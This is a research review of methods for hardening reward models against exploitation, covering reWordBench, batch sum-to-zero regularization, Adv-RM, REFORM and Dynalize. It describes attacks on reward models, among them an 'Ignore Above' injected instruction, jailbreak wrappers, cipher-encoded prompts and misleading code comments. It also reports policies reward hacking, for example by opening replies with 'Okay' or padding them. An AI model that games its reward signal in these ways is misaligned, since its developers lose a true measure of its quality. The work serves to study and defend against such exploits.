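Two papers made reward models more robust by adding a single term to the training loss, but only one of the terms lowered accuracy. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) penalized a reward model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The model's accuracy on RewardBench fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the section. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) penalized a reward model when the average reward in a training batch moved away from zero. That model's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to about a point.

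### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with numerical ratings of each response on five scales. Their reward model learns to predict the ratings directly, without pairs, and a weighted sum of the five predictions gives the reward. The language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase of every response. With s for the rating of response y, and y′ for its paraphrase, the loss is

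loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term measures how well the model predicts the rating, and the second grows with the gap between the two scores. In the main experiments, α was 10. The second term resembles the penalty in TRADES, but the training is milder because it does not search for the paraphrase that changes the score most.

The paraphrases are also extra training data, which could change the model even without a penalty. As a control, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model that treats each paraphrase as one more response with the same rating:

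control loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

Both losses are zero when both scores equal the rating, so they differ only where the model can't fit the ratings exactly. Suppose that a rating is the sum of a part due to content and a part due to wording, and that a paraphrase keeps the content but replaces the wording at random. The reward model counts content in full and wording with a weight of k. Measured in units of the wording's variance, the average losses are

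with the penalty: (1 − k)² + 2αk²

with the control: (1 − k)² + 1 + k²

The loss with the penalty is lowest at k = 1/(1 + 2α), which is 1/21 for α = 10, so the penalty removes about 95% of the model's use of wording. The control loss, which adds paraphrases as data, is lowest at k = 1/2, so it removes half. If wording affects how people rate responses, both methods reduce accuracy, and the penalty reduces it more.

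Real paraphrases change less than this. Llama's instructions were to keep the style and exact meaning, so the penalty acts on word choice more than on length or layout.

### Twenty-eight ways to alter a test pair

To measure robustness, Wu and colleagues altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the better response better:

- Nine apply fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks at each end of the text. Another, called Ignore Above, pastes the preferred response into the prompt along with an instruction to ignore it.
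- Ten imitate natural noise, such as typos, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back.
- Nine target code, maths or safety. They include renaming the variables in a program and wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt, a text designed to make a language model drop its safety rules.

Wu and colleagues designed these changes by hand, without looking for the weaknesses of any particular model. They expect an attack tailored to one model to do more damage.

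Ordinary reward models still did badly. Among seven leading public ones, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Ignore Above lowered one model's accuracy from 87% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. Another change, which adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one, lowered one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. A human reader might also mark down a program with misleading comments, so not every such reversal is clearly an error.

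### Accuracy on original and altered pairs

The table gives the accuracy of the three models that Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2. The figures for altered pairs are averages over all the changes that apply to a section.

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Standard training | Paraphrases as data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| | Altered | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
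| Chat Hard | Original | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| | Altered | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | Original | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| | Altered | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | Original | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| | Altered | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every section. It raised accuracy on the altered pairs by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three sections and lowered it by 2.2 points in Safety.

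Most of the drop in accuracy on the original pairs came from training on the paraphrases at all. The control, which used them as ordinary data, lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on Chat Hard, 4.8 on Safety and 1.4 on Reasoning, compared with 4.2, 5.7 and 1.7 with the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy much more than the control only on Chat. It also gave higher accuracy than the control on altered pairs in all four sections, so a developer who already trains on paraphrases gives up little by switching to the penalty.

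Paraphrases could lower accuracy for several reasons. Raghunathan's three-feature example shows that even correctly labelled extra data can make a model less accurate. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the machine-written text by hand, so some labels may also be wrong. If a paraphrase drops the detail that earned a response its rating, the model learns to ignore that detail. Tramèr and colleagues found the same excessive insensitivity in image classifiers.

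In the published version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty and measured accuracy on the original pairs and under Ignore Above.

| Penalty weight α | Original pairs | Ignore Above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% |

Going from no penalty to a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the original pairs and raised it by 8.8 under Ignore Above. Going from 1 to 20 lowered the first by another 2.2 points and raised the second by 35. TRADES had the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, where the first increases in weight added the most robustness for each point of accuracy lost. In the reward model, much of the loss appears as soon as training uses paraphrases at all, which agrees with the result for the control. Wu and colleagues note that the best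 weight differs from one kind of change to another, so the pattern may not hold for the other 27 kinds.

The drop in accuracy over all pairs is probably real. The five models with a penalty average 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the model without one scored 3.6 points above that average. With 2,985 pairs, the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about one point. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as α increases, and its rise from 80.8% to 83.3% between weights of 3 and 5 suggests that training runs also vary by a point or two. The drops in single sections are less certain, because the standard error of a difference can reach two points on Chat and three on Chat Hard.

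### Overfitting as an explanation

Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting may inflate accuracy on RewardBench and that the altered pairs better measure a reward model's quality, so they don't regard the lower scores on the original pairs as a real loss. In the extreme case, a model that had memorized the benchmark would score 100% on the original pairs and could score 0% on the altered ones.

In every maths pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore get these pairs right by preferring boxes, without checking any maths. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, nine of ten public models became less accurate. The largest drop was from 95% to 73%. If the format helps that model on the original pairs as much as it hurts on the swapped ones, its accuracy without the effect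 of format would be about 84%, 11 points below its score on the original pairs.

This proves that RewardBench can overstate accuracy, but not that the paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy by removing the overstatement. HelpSteer2 contains no maths problems as such, so a model trained on it had little chance to learn a preference for boxed answers. The Reasoning section, which contains the maths pairs, also lost the least accuracy.

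Chat Hard, whose pairs differ in subtle ways, allows a more direct check. If the standard model led there because of familiar wording, paraphrasing every pair should remove its lead. Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points, to 64.0%, and the regularized model's by 6.4 points, to 60.0%. The standard model therefore kept its four-point lead, even though paraphrasing is the change the penalty targets. The regularized model's advantage on altered Chat Hard pairs came entirely from other kinds of changes. However, Chat Hard has only 456 pairs, so a four-point lead could still be due to chance.

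The Safety results are the hardest to explain by overfitting, because accuracy fell on both the original and the altered pairs. An inflated score can explain a drop on the original pairs but not on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty didn't help on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. That might explain why accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell. As they acknowledge, HelpSteer2 has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, yet accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs rose.

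Another possibility is that wording carries real information about safety. Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's score by 11.8 points on Safety and by only 4.9 to 6.6 points elsewhere, so the model relied more on wording in that section. Many refusals use stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which help a reward model recognize safe responses. A model that gives less weight to exact wording would recognize fewer safe responses in either version of the test. If this is right, the penalty removed a cue that, like the one in Tsipras's example, is informative on ordinary data and easy for a policy to imitate.

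Overfitting is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the loss, and a poor one for Safety and probably for Chat Hard.

### Policies selected with the regularized model

Wu and colleagues then used two methods to compare how well the standard and regularized reward models guide a policy. The first was best-of-64, on the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and on 3,000 prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The second was to fine-tune the starting model on the best-of-64 responses to UltraFeedback prompts and then sample one response to each RewardBench prompt. Two language models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the results.

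The regularized model led to better responses in every comparison, with win rates of up to 59%. Policies built with these reward models beat the starting model 60% to 80% of the time. So the regularized model was at least as good at picking responses, even though it was about three points less accurate on RewardBench.

The advantage is less certain when answer length is controlled. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 to 250 pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (words or parts of words). With Llama as the judge, the regularized model won 58%, 57% and 52% of these pairs in the three settings. With Qwen, it won 50%, 54% and 47%. Each figure has a standard error of three to five percentage points, so the Qwen results are consistent with no advantage. Llama also wrote the paraphrases used in training, so it is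 the less independent judge.

Neither method optimizes very strongly against the reward model, since best-of-64 has a divergence of only 3.2 from the starting model. The win rates therefore don't show whether a policy trained with reinforcement learning would take longer to exploit the regularized model. A later study got weak results from training on paraphrases.

### Large hidden states and overconfident scores

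Hong and colleagues looked for the source of exploitability in the size of a reward model's internal representations. The score w · h, where h is the representation of a response (its hidden state), equals

score = |w| · |h| · cos ψ

where |w| and |h| are the lengths, or norms, of the two lists and ψ is the angle between them. A response can therefore score well because its hidden state points in the right direction or because its hidden state is large.

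The Bradley–Terry loss encourages large hidden states. A correctly ordered pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the gap is two points, 0.018 when it is four, and 0.0003 when it is eight. The loss never reaches zero, so a model can still lower it by widening the gap in pairs it already orders correctly. Hong and colleagues found that |w| stays close to its initial value of 1 during training. Instead, the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew and varied more from pair to pair, with a long tail of very large values.

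The norm's effect on the score does little harm on familiar responses, because the model was trained to rank them correctly. On unfamiliar responses, the norm can be large for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, a good response with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 3, while a mediocre one with a norm of 40 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 4. Training a policy on these scores favours the mediocre response and leads to overoptimization.

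Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" differently, to mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stagnates or gets worse on unfamiliar data. This is closer to what most researchers call overfitting. The two problems are related because a policy produces more and more unfamiliar responses as it is optimized.

### Keeping the average reward at zero

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds one term to the ordinary loss:

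loss = Bradley–Terry loss + c · (average reward in the batch)²

The average covers the preferred and rejected responses of every pair in the batch, and c was 0.001 in most experiments.

The added term need not reduce accuracy. The two scores in a pair can be written as m + g/2 and m − g/2, where m is their average and g is the gap between them. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on g, while the added term depends only on m because the gaps cancel when the scores are averaged over the batch. Training can therefore reduce the added term by shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged.

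Hong and colleagues say that the term pushes back on each score in proportion to its size. The formula implies something weaker. Its gradient with respect to the score is the same for every response in a batch, and a batch with scores of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty. What the term directly prevents is a drift of all scores in one direction. For randomly drawn batches of B pairs, its expected value is

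(mean of m)² + (variance of m)/B

so it also discourages large differences in level between prompts, though only slightly when B is 128, the batch size in these experiments.

Any effect on the size of hidden states must therefore be indirect. Hong and colleagues found that hidden-state norms varied much less in models trained with the term and had a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar responses. In ordinary models, the range shifted from one kind of data to another.

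### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the test pairs resemble its training data. Hong and colleagues measured this with UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models. A public reward model called ArmoRM served as the gold reward and supplied all the labels. The training set had 51,200 prompts with one pair of responses each. There were four test sets:

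- The familiar set used the other two responses to the training prompts.
- The new-prompt set used prompts outside the training set and responses from the same pool of models.
- The new-model set used the training prompts and responses from four other language models.
- The last set combined new prompts with responses from the four other models.

They reported accuracy for the familiar set and Kendall's τ for the others. Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the four responses. It is 1 when all six pairs are in the same order and −1 when all are in the opposite order. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which the table uses to put all the results on one scale.

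| Reward model | Loss | Familiar | New prompts | New models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| | With batch term | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| | With batch term | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | Ordinary | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| | With batch term | 84.9% | 85.1% | 82.0% | 81.5% |
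| Qwen2.5, 3B | Ordinary | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| | With batch term | 85.4% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% |

The batch term showed no sign of reducing accuracy. On familiar data, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. When the prompts and models were both new, it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points in three of the four reward models and made almost no difference in the fourth.

New prompts hardly affected accuracy, but responses from new language models lowered it by three to six points, of which the batch term recovered about one point at best. A policy's responses also change during training, so accuracy on familiar data probably overstates how well a reward model ranks the policy's responses.

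Hong and colleagues tested their explanation with other losses. One pushes the scores of preferred responses above zero and those of rejected responses below it, which should enlarge the hidden states. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points on familiar data and by 0.6 to 1.8 points with new prompts and models. Another divides the gap between two scores by their combined size, so that making both scores larger doesn't reduce the loss. It lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.4 points on familiar data and by 2.9 to 5.3 points with new prompts and models. The size of a score is evidently useful information, and a hardening method that discards it can lower accuracy more than the paraphrase penalty did.

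These figures measure agreement with ArmoRM, which gives consistent labels, unlike human annotators.

### Hard and easy pairs in RM-Bench

Hong and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public collection of about 80,000 high-quality comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench. This benchmark pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and varies how elaborate the style of each is. The incorrect response has the more elaborate style in hard pairs, and the correct response does in easy pairs.

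| Weight c of the batch term | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks. The gain is limited to the hard pairs, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points at the highest weight. Accuracy on easy pairs fell by 6.5 points, and overall accuracy didn't change. The makers of the training data released the model in the first row, so its training may have differed in other ways, but the trend continues across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves.

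One would expect a reward model that relies less on style to gain accuracy on hard pairs and lose it on easy ones, as happened here. The formula for the batch term doesn't predict this change, because the term doesn't constrain the gap between two responses' rewards. The change must come from what the model learned while training with the term. Hong and colleagues consider it an improvement because RM-Bench found that the resulting policy's quality correlates best with accuracy on hard pairs and hardly at all with accuracy on easy ones.

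The contrast with the paraphrase penalty also depends partly on the benchmark. RM-Bench balances pairs in which style favors the better response with pairs in which it favors the worse one, so the loss on the first kind and the gain on the second cancel. The same change would have lowered accuracy on a benchmark where the better response usually also looked better.

### Policies trained with the batch term

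Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models from their first experiment and scored its outputs with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The ArmoRM score stopped rising in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the one trained with the batch term. This is direct evidence of lower exploitability, though part of the effect could come from smaller reward differences, which slow the policy's drift as a stronger KL penalty would.

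They also trained a policy against the 8-billion-parameter model, with c set to 0.001, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark uses a judge model to compare a policy's answers with those of a reference model, and corrects for length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the batch term | 1,337 | 9.02% |

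The paper describes the difference in win rate as a 7% gain, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a single win rate near 9% has a standard error of roughly one point, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

The difference in length is much larger. The policy trained with the batch term gave answers 40% shorter than the starting model's, at about the same measured quality as the other trained policy. The batch term produced a reward model under which short answers did better, consistent with the RM-Bench results. It did more than stop a policy from padding its answers, since the ordinary reward model had not made answers longer in this experiment.

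### Removing information and limiting scores

The paraphrase penalty makes a response and its paraphrase score alike, so any quality that differs between them can no longer affect the score much. If people's ratings depend on that quality, the model loses information it needs to predict them. The batch term restricts the overall level of the scores and, indirectly, their size. It doesn't require any two responses to the same prompt to score alike, and shifting all scores by the same amount or multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking.

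Hong and colleagues' measurements of hidden states support this account. They computed the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. For the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. With the batch term, it was 33 on the training data and still 34 on RM-Bench. The ordinary model had compressed its training responses into fewer directions, and unfamiliar responses spread beyond them. The batch term kept more of the variation among training responses, so the model had more information for ranking new ones.

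Part of the contrast in accuracy may come from differences between the experiments besides the loss terms. Wu and colleagues trained on ratings and tested on RewardBench, which differs from HelpSteer2 in both prompts and responses. Hong and colleagues trained on pairs, and in their first experiment one reward model labeled both the training and test data.

Two methods from 2024 also restrict what a reward model's hidden states contain. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, deliberately remove information. Their model turns each response into a short list of numbers, adds random noise to them, and computes the score from the result. The loss is

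loss = Bradley–Terry loss + β · (KL divergence of the noisy numbers from a standard normal distribution)

with the divergence added up over the two responses in a pair. A number that is the same random noise for every response has no divergence and costs nothing. Training therefore preserves a difference between responses only if it improves the prediction of the labels by more than it costs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the same loss.

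Miao and colleagues want to filter out features, such as length, that correlate with the labels but don't matter to people. The loss can't distinguish these from features that do matter, because it contains only the labels. If length predicts the labels well, training will tend to keep it. InfoRM does remove detail that predicts the labels weakly or not at all, including accidental patterns in noisy data. They evaluated it mainly by the policies it produced. In simulations with a gold reward and 25% of the labels deliberately reversed, the gold reward fell late in training with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM.

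*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tries instead to preserve information. It trains its model, GRM, to keep generating text while learning to score responses, which prevents the hidden states from specializing too narrowly in the comparisons. On RewardBench, whose pairs are new to the model, GRM raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 84.7 to 87.0 with the same training data. The benefit was larger when data were scarce. When the training data were cut to 40,000 comparisons, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.3 to 68.2, while GRM's fell from 79.5 to 78.3.

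Higher accuracy on unfamiliar pairs did not make GRM robust. Wu and colleagues tested a public 8-billion-parameter GRM model. Its accuracy fell from 92% on the original pairs to 58% under Ignore Above, and to 28% when they encoded the prompt in a simple letter-substitution cipher and explained the cipher. The accuracy of another public model of the same size, trained without GRM's text-generation term, fell from 91% to 82% under Ignore Above and to 66% with the cipher.

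## Adding discovered exploits to the training data

The loss terms in the previous experiments don't use information about which bad responses a reward model overrates. A developer can also search for those responses and add them to the training data with the correct label. Three research groups have done this and measured preference accuracy before and after. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points in one experiment and by 0.1 in another, and it fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two datasets in the third. These changes are small, but in one of the experiments a policy later exploited the repaired reward model.

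### How Adv-RM finds exploits

Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, uses two reward models that have learned similar preferences in separate training runs. A policy is trained with reinforcement learning to write responses that the first model scores highly and the second scores very low. Two such models usually agree about responses similar to their training data, so a wide gap suggests that the response is unlike that data and that the high score is a mistake.

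Adv-RM keeps only responses with an unusually large gap, because only a large gap is informative. In the gold-reward experiments, the gap's correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 among the starting model's own responses and −0.70 among the adversarial policy's.

The search succeeded against three leading public reward models. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses for each attack method, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged the higher-scoring response worse in 100% of Adv-RM's pairs for one reward model, 83% for another and 79% for the third. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Exploits found in one model rarely worked on another.

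Ordinary policies rarely write responses this bad. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, and its responses met their stricter test of a successful attack on only 1% to 3% of prompts. Many of the responses were still good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM thus trains a reward model on much cruder failures than an ordinary run tends to produce.

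### RewardBench accuracy after adversarial training

Bukharin and colleagues pair each of about 1,000 exploits with a response from the starting model that the reward model scores above average, and label that response as preferred. They then retrain the reward model and attack it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer works.

The table compares an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with one hardened in this way. The paper gives percentages without error bars. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages and the number of pairs in each section.

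| RewardBench section | Ordinary | Adv-RM | Change in correct pairs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% | −4 of 358 | 1.3 points |
| Chat Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% | +13 of 456 | 3.2 points |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% | −2 of 740 | 1.8 points |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% | about +19 of 1,431 | 1.1 points |
| Average of the sections | 83.3% | 84.0% | | 1.0 point |

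All of these differences could be sampling error. The standard errors are somewhat too high because they treat the two models as if they were tested on different pairs. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the average falls to 0.7 points, which is still as large as the gain. The drop on Chat is four pairs, and the gain on Chat Hard, which appears to be the largest effect, is smaller than its standard error.

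The results make a large loss unlikely. With a standard error of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the average runs from about −1.3 to +2.7 points. By comparison, Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered the same average by 3.7 points. A loss of one point is still consistent with the data, though, and training runs that differ only in their random seed can vary by that much.

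The theory from image classifiers also predicts little loss here, because no good response looks like a repeated prompt or a page of gibberish.

### Longer stable training

The hardened reward models mainly delayed the decline in policy quality. On real preference data, an ordinary run reached its best result after about 80 steps. With a hardened reward model, the policy stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in an ordinary run. In the gold-reward experiments, hardening raised the peak gold reward only slightly.

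A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But developers have no gold reward to consult during a real run, so a longer safe period is valuable. The small gain in best-case quality also fits the RewardBench results. A policy's best result depends on how well the reward model ranks ordinary good responses, and Adv-RM seems to have changed that ranking very little.

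Bukharin and colleagues also tested RRM, a simpler method that adds pairs in which one response answers a different prompt, without searching for exploits. It did well too, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM. Part of the delay may therefore come from showing the reward model any obviously bad responses, which ordinary comparisons rarely contain.

### Checkpoints chosen by RewardBench score

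Bukharin and colleagues tried four learning rates, saved several versions of each reward model during training, and chose among the versions by their RewardBench scores. The accuracies in the table therefore come from the same test used to choose the models.

Picking the version with the highest score inflates the scores. If 20 versions are equally accurate and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will be about 0.9 points above the true accuracy on average. Most of this inflation cancels when comparing the ordinary model with the hardened one if each was picked from the same number of versions.

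Selecting a version by its RewardBench score could also hide a real loss of accuracy. If the adversarial pairs reduced accuracy in some versions but not others, this selection removes the damaged ones. That is a sensible way to build a reward model, but it measures the loss only on the pairs used for selection, and accuracy on other pairs could have fallen. A second test set that played no part in the selection would show whether it did.

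### Labels without human judgement

Adv-RM uses no human labels for its adversarial pairs. It counts a response as bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough, and this can go wrong in two ways.

If the second reward model underrates a good response that the first scores correctly, the response enters the training data as a bad example. The human evaluation suggests how often this might happen. For two of the three public reward models, people did not confirm the automatic label in about a fifth of the pairs, because they either preferred the supposed exploit or saw no clear difference. The labels were more reliable in the gold-reward experiments, where at least 93% of attacks met the strict test. Ordinary preference data are much noisier, but their errors can favor or penalize unusual responses, whereas errors in Adv-RM's labels always penalize them.

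As in Bai and colleagues' comparison of two reward models, a flaw that both models share produces no gap, so the search misses it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Adv-RM is therefore best at finding flaws that arise by chance in a single training run and worst at finding biases that people's choices introduce into every run.

### Too much adversarial data

In the gold-reward experiments, the final policy was best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs. Adding more made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the pairs because they are too similar.

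The way the added pairs are constructed suggests how this could happen. In each pair, the preferred response is typical of the starting model and the rejected one is not, so a reward model can get all of the pairs right by learning that unusual responses are bad. A small penalty on unusual responses removes exploits. A larger one would also lower the scores of unusual responses that are better than anything the starting model normally writes, and a policy has to find such responses to improve.

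RewardBench might not reveal this kind of loss, because its responses come from many sources and few of its pairs compare a typical response with an unusually good one. Bukharin and colleagues report RewardBench accuracy for only one hardened model, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell along with policy quality when more exploits were added.

### REFORM and guided decoding

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to generate responses that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, starts with one language model that follows the preferences in the data and another that has learned the reverse. As each model writes, REFORM uses the reward model to choose among likely next words, favoring low scores for the first model and high scores for the second. This produces good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.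 Adv-RM produces only the second kind.

They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model orders most confidently, keep the variants that reverse the order, and retrain from scratch on the old and new pairs together. This makes each training set 10% larger. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter reward model on two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour, each with 512 test examples.

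| Dataset | Original pairs | Added pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 42,537 | 4,253 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 7,390 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that REFORM makes a reward model more robust without sacrificing its quality, but their tests are too small to show that quality is unaffected. The drops in accuracy correspond to about three and nine test pairs. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of each difference is 1.4 points, so the BeaverTails result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of more than four points.

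Noisy test labels also make a drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured change in accuracy is 1 − 2e times the change against correct labels. With 30% of labels wrong, which is plausible for raw crowdworker choices, a measured drop of 1.7 points corresponds to a drop of about 4.3 points against correct labels.

To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter the test responses by padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. They then compared how much accuracy each reward model lost. In the version published in 2026, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%, but the hardened model did slightly worse on capitalization. The paper's examples of discovered failures include padded, misspelled and oddly capitalized responses, so the test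 mostly covers kinds of failure that the method had already found and trained on.

### A misspelled refusal as a preferred response

REFORM's automatic labels raise a different problem from Adv-RM's. In one example from the workshop version of the paper, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The human-preferred answer, suggesting glitter or confetti, scores 3.2, and a rejected answer, suggesting dirt or cat litter, scores 0.7. The generated response, a rambling refusal full of misspellings, scores −3.6. REFORM treats this score as an error because the language model that wrote the refusal follows the preferences in the data.

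The refusal is harmless, but it is barely readable and the request is mild, so a person may not prefer it to the cat litter response. Training on such pairs teaches a reward model to give less weight to spelling and clarity, which people value. Pathmanathan and Huang used two language models to check whether the generated responses were as harmless as the originals, but that check does not cover their overall quality.

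A reward model that tolerates garbled text could also be easier to exploit. Pathmanathan and Huang answer this objection by arguing that a policy stays close to its starting model, so one that begins with clean text should not drift towards garbled text. Their policies' responses did remain readable, and a judge model rated them as harmless as before or slightly more so. But they selected the best of only 16 responses in one test and stopped reinforcement learning early in another. Neither test shows what would happen under strong optimization, where the KL penalty gives limited protection.

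### Training on failures alone

The workshop version contains the clearest evidence that adversarial pairs can damage preference accuracy. Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the finished BeaverTails reward model on the discovered failures alone, and its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to guessing. An extra term that kept the hidden states near their original values raised this only to 52.3%. Retraining from scratch on all the data together gave 67.0%.

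Part of the collapse may be unrelated to exploits, because a model that continues training on any narrow set of examples can lose what it learned before. Still, training on the same failures caused a drop of 17 points without the ordinary data and fewer than two with it. This matches Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation for image classifiers, that enough ordinary data prevents extra examples from doing harm.

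Training a reward model a little longer on its mistakes therefore isn't enough to repair it. Editing the weights directly may be a better shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that their HARVE edit gave better results than fine-tuning.

### A repaired reward model exploited again

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a repaired reward model long enough to see whether the policy would find new exploits. The task was clinical counselling. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 preference examples based on psychologists' annotations. They measured true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

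With the original reward model, the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The paper's own remedy, Dynalize, does not change the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's responses and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A judge model then subtracts a penalty from the reward of each response that shows one of these habits. With Dynalize, the rating peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

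By the end, Dynalize had produced a list of 20 bad habits and many responses that showed them. Baldo and colleagues used these to test whether better training data would have been enough. In each new pair, the preferred response scored in the top quarter and had none of the habits, while the rejected response to the same prompt had at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original model.

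The new model failed in the same way as the old one. The MindEval rating rose at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new model and found 15 bad habits, which they describe as mostly different from the original ones.

### Old habits and new ones

The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. Judging by their descriptions, at least six of the 15 entries on the new list closely match entries on the old one. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both under the same name, and both include long explanations of the clinical reasons for a suggestion, restating the patient's words before asking a question, and questions that offer a menu of answers. So the retraining did not fully remove even the habits it targeted.

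Some of the new habits are the reverse of old ones. Most entries on the original list concern padding, but the new list includes brief, generic sign-offs and replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that end a conversation without any warmth. The added pairs may have trained the new reward model to favor shorter replies, a preference the policy could now exploit. If so, the repair replaced one bias with its opposite and did not change average accuracy.

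The lists are imperfect evidence, however. They contain only the habits that a language model identified, and the new list does not show how common each habit was. The language model's instructions mention stacked questions as a typical pattern, which may explain why they keep appearing on the lists. Baldo and colleagues also did not run Dynalize twice in the same setting with the original reward model, so it is unclear how much two lists would differ without any retraining.

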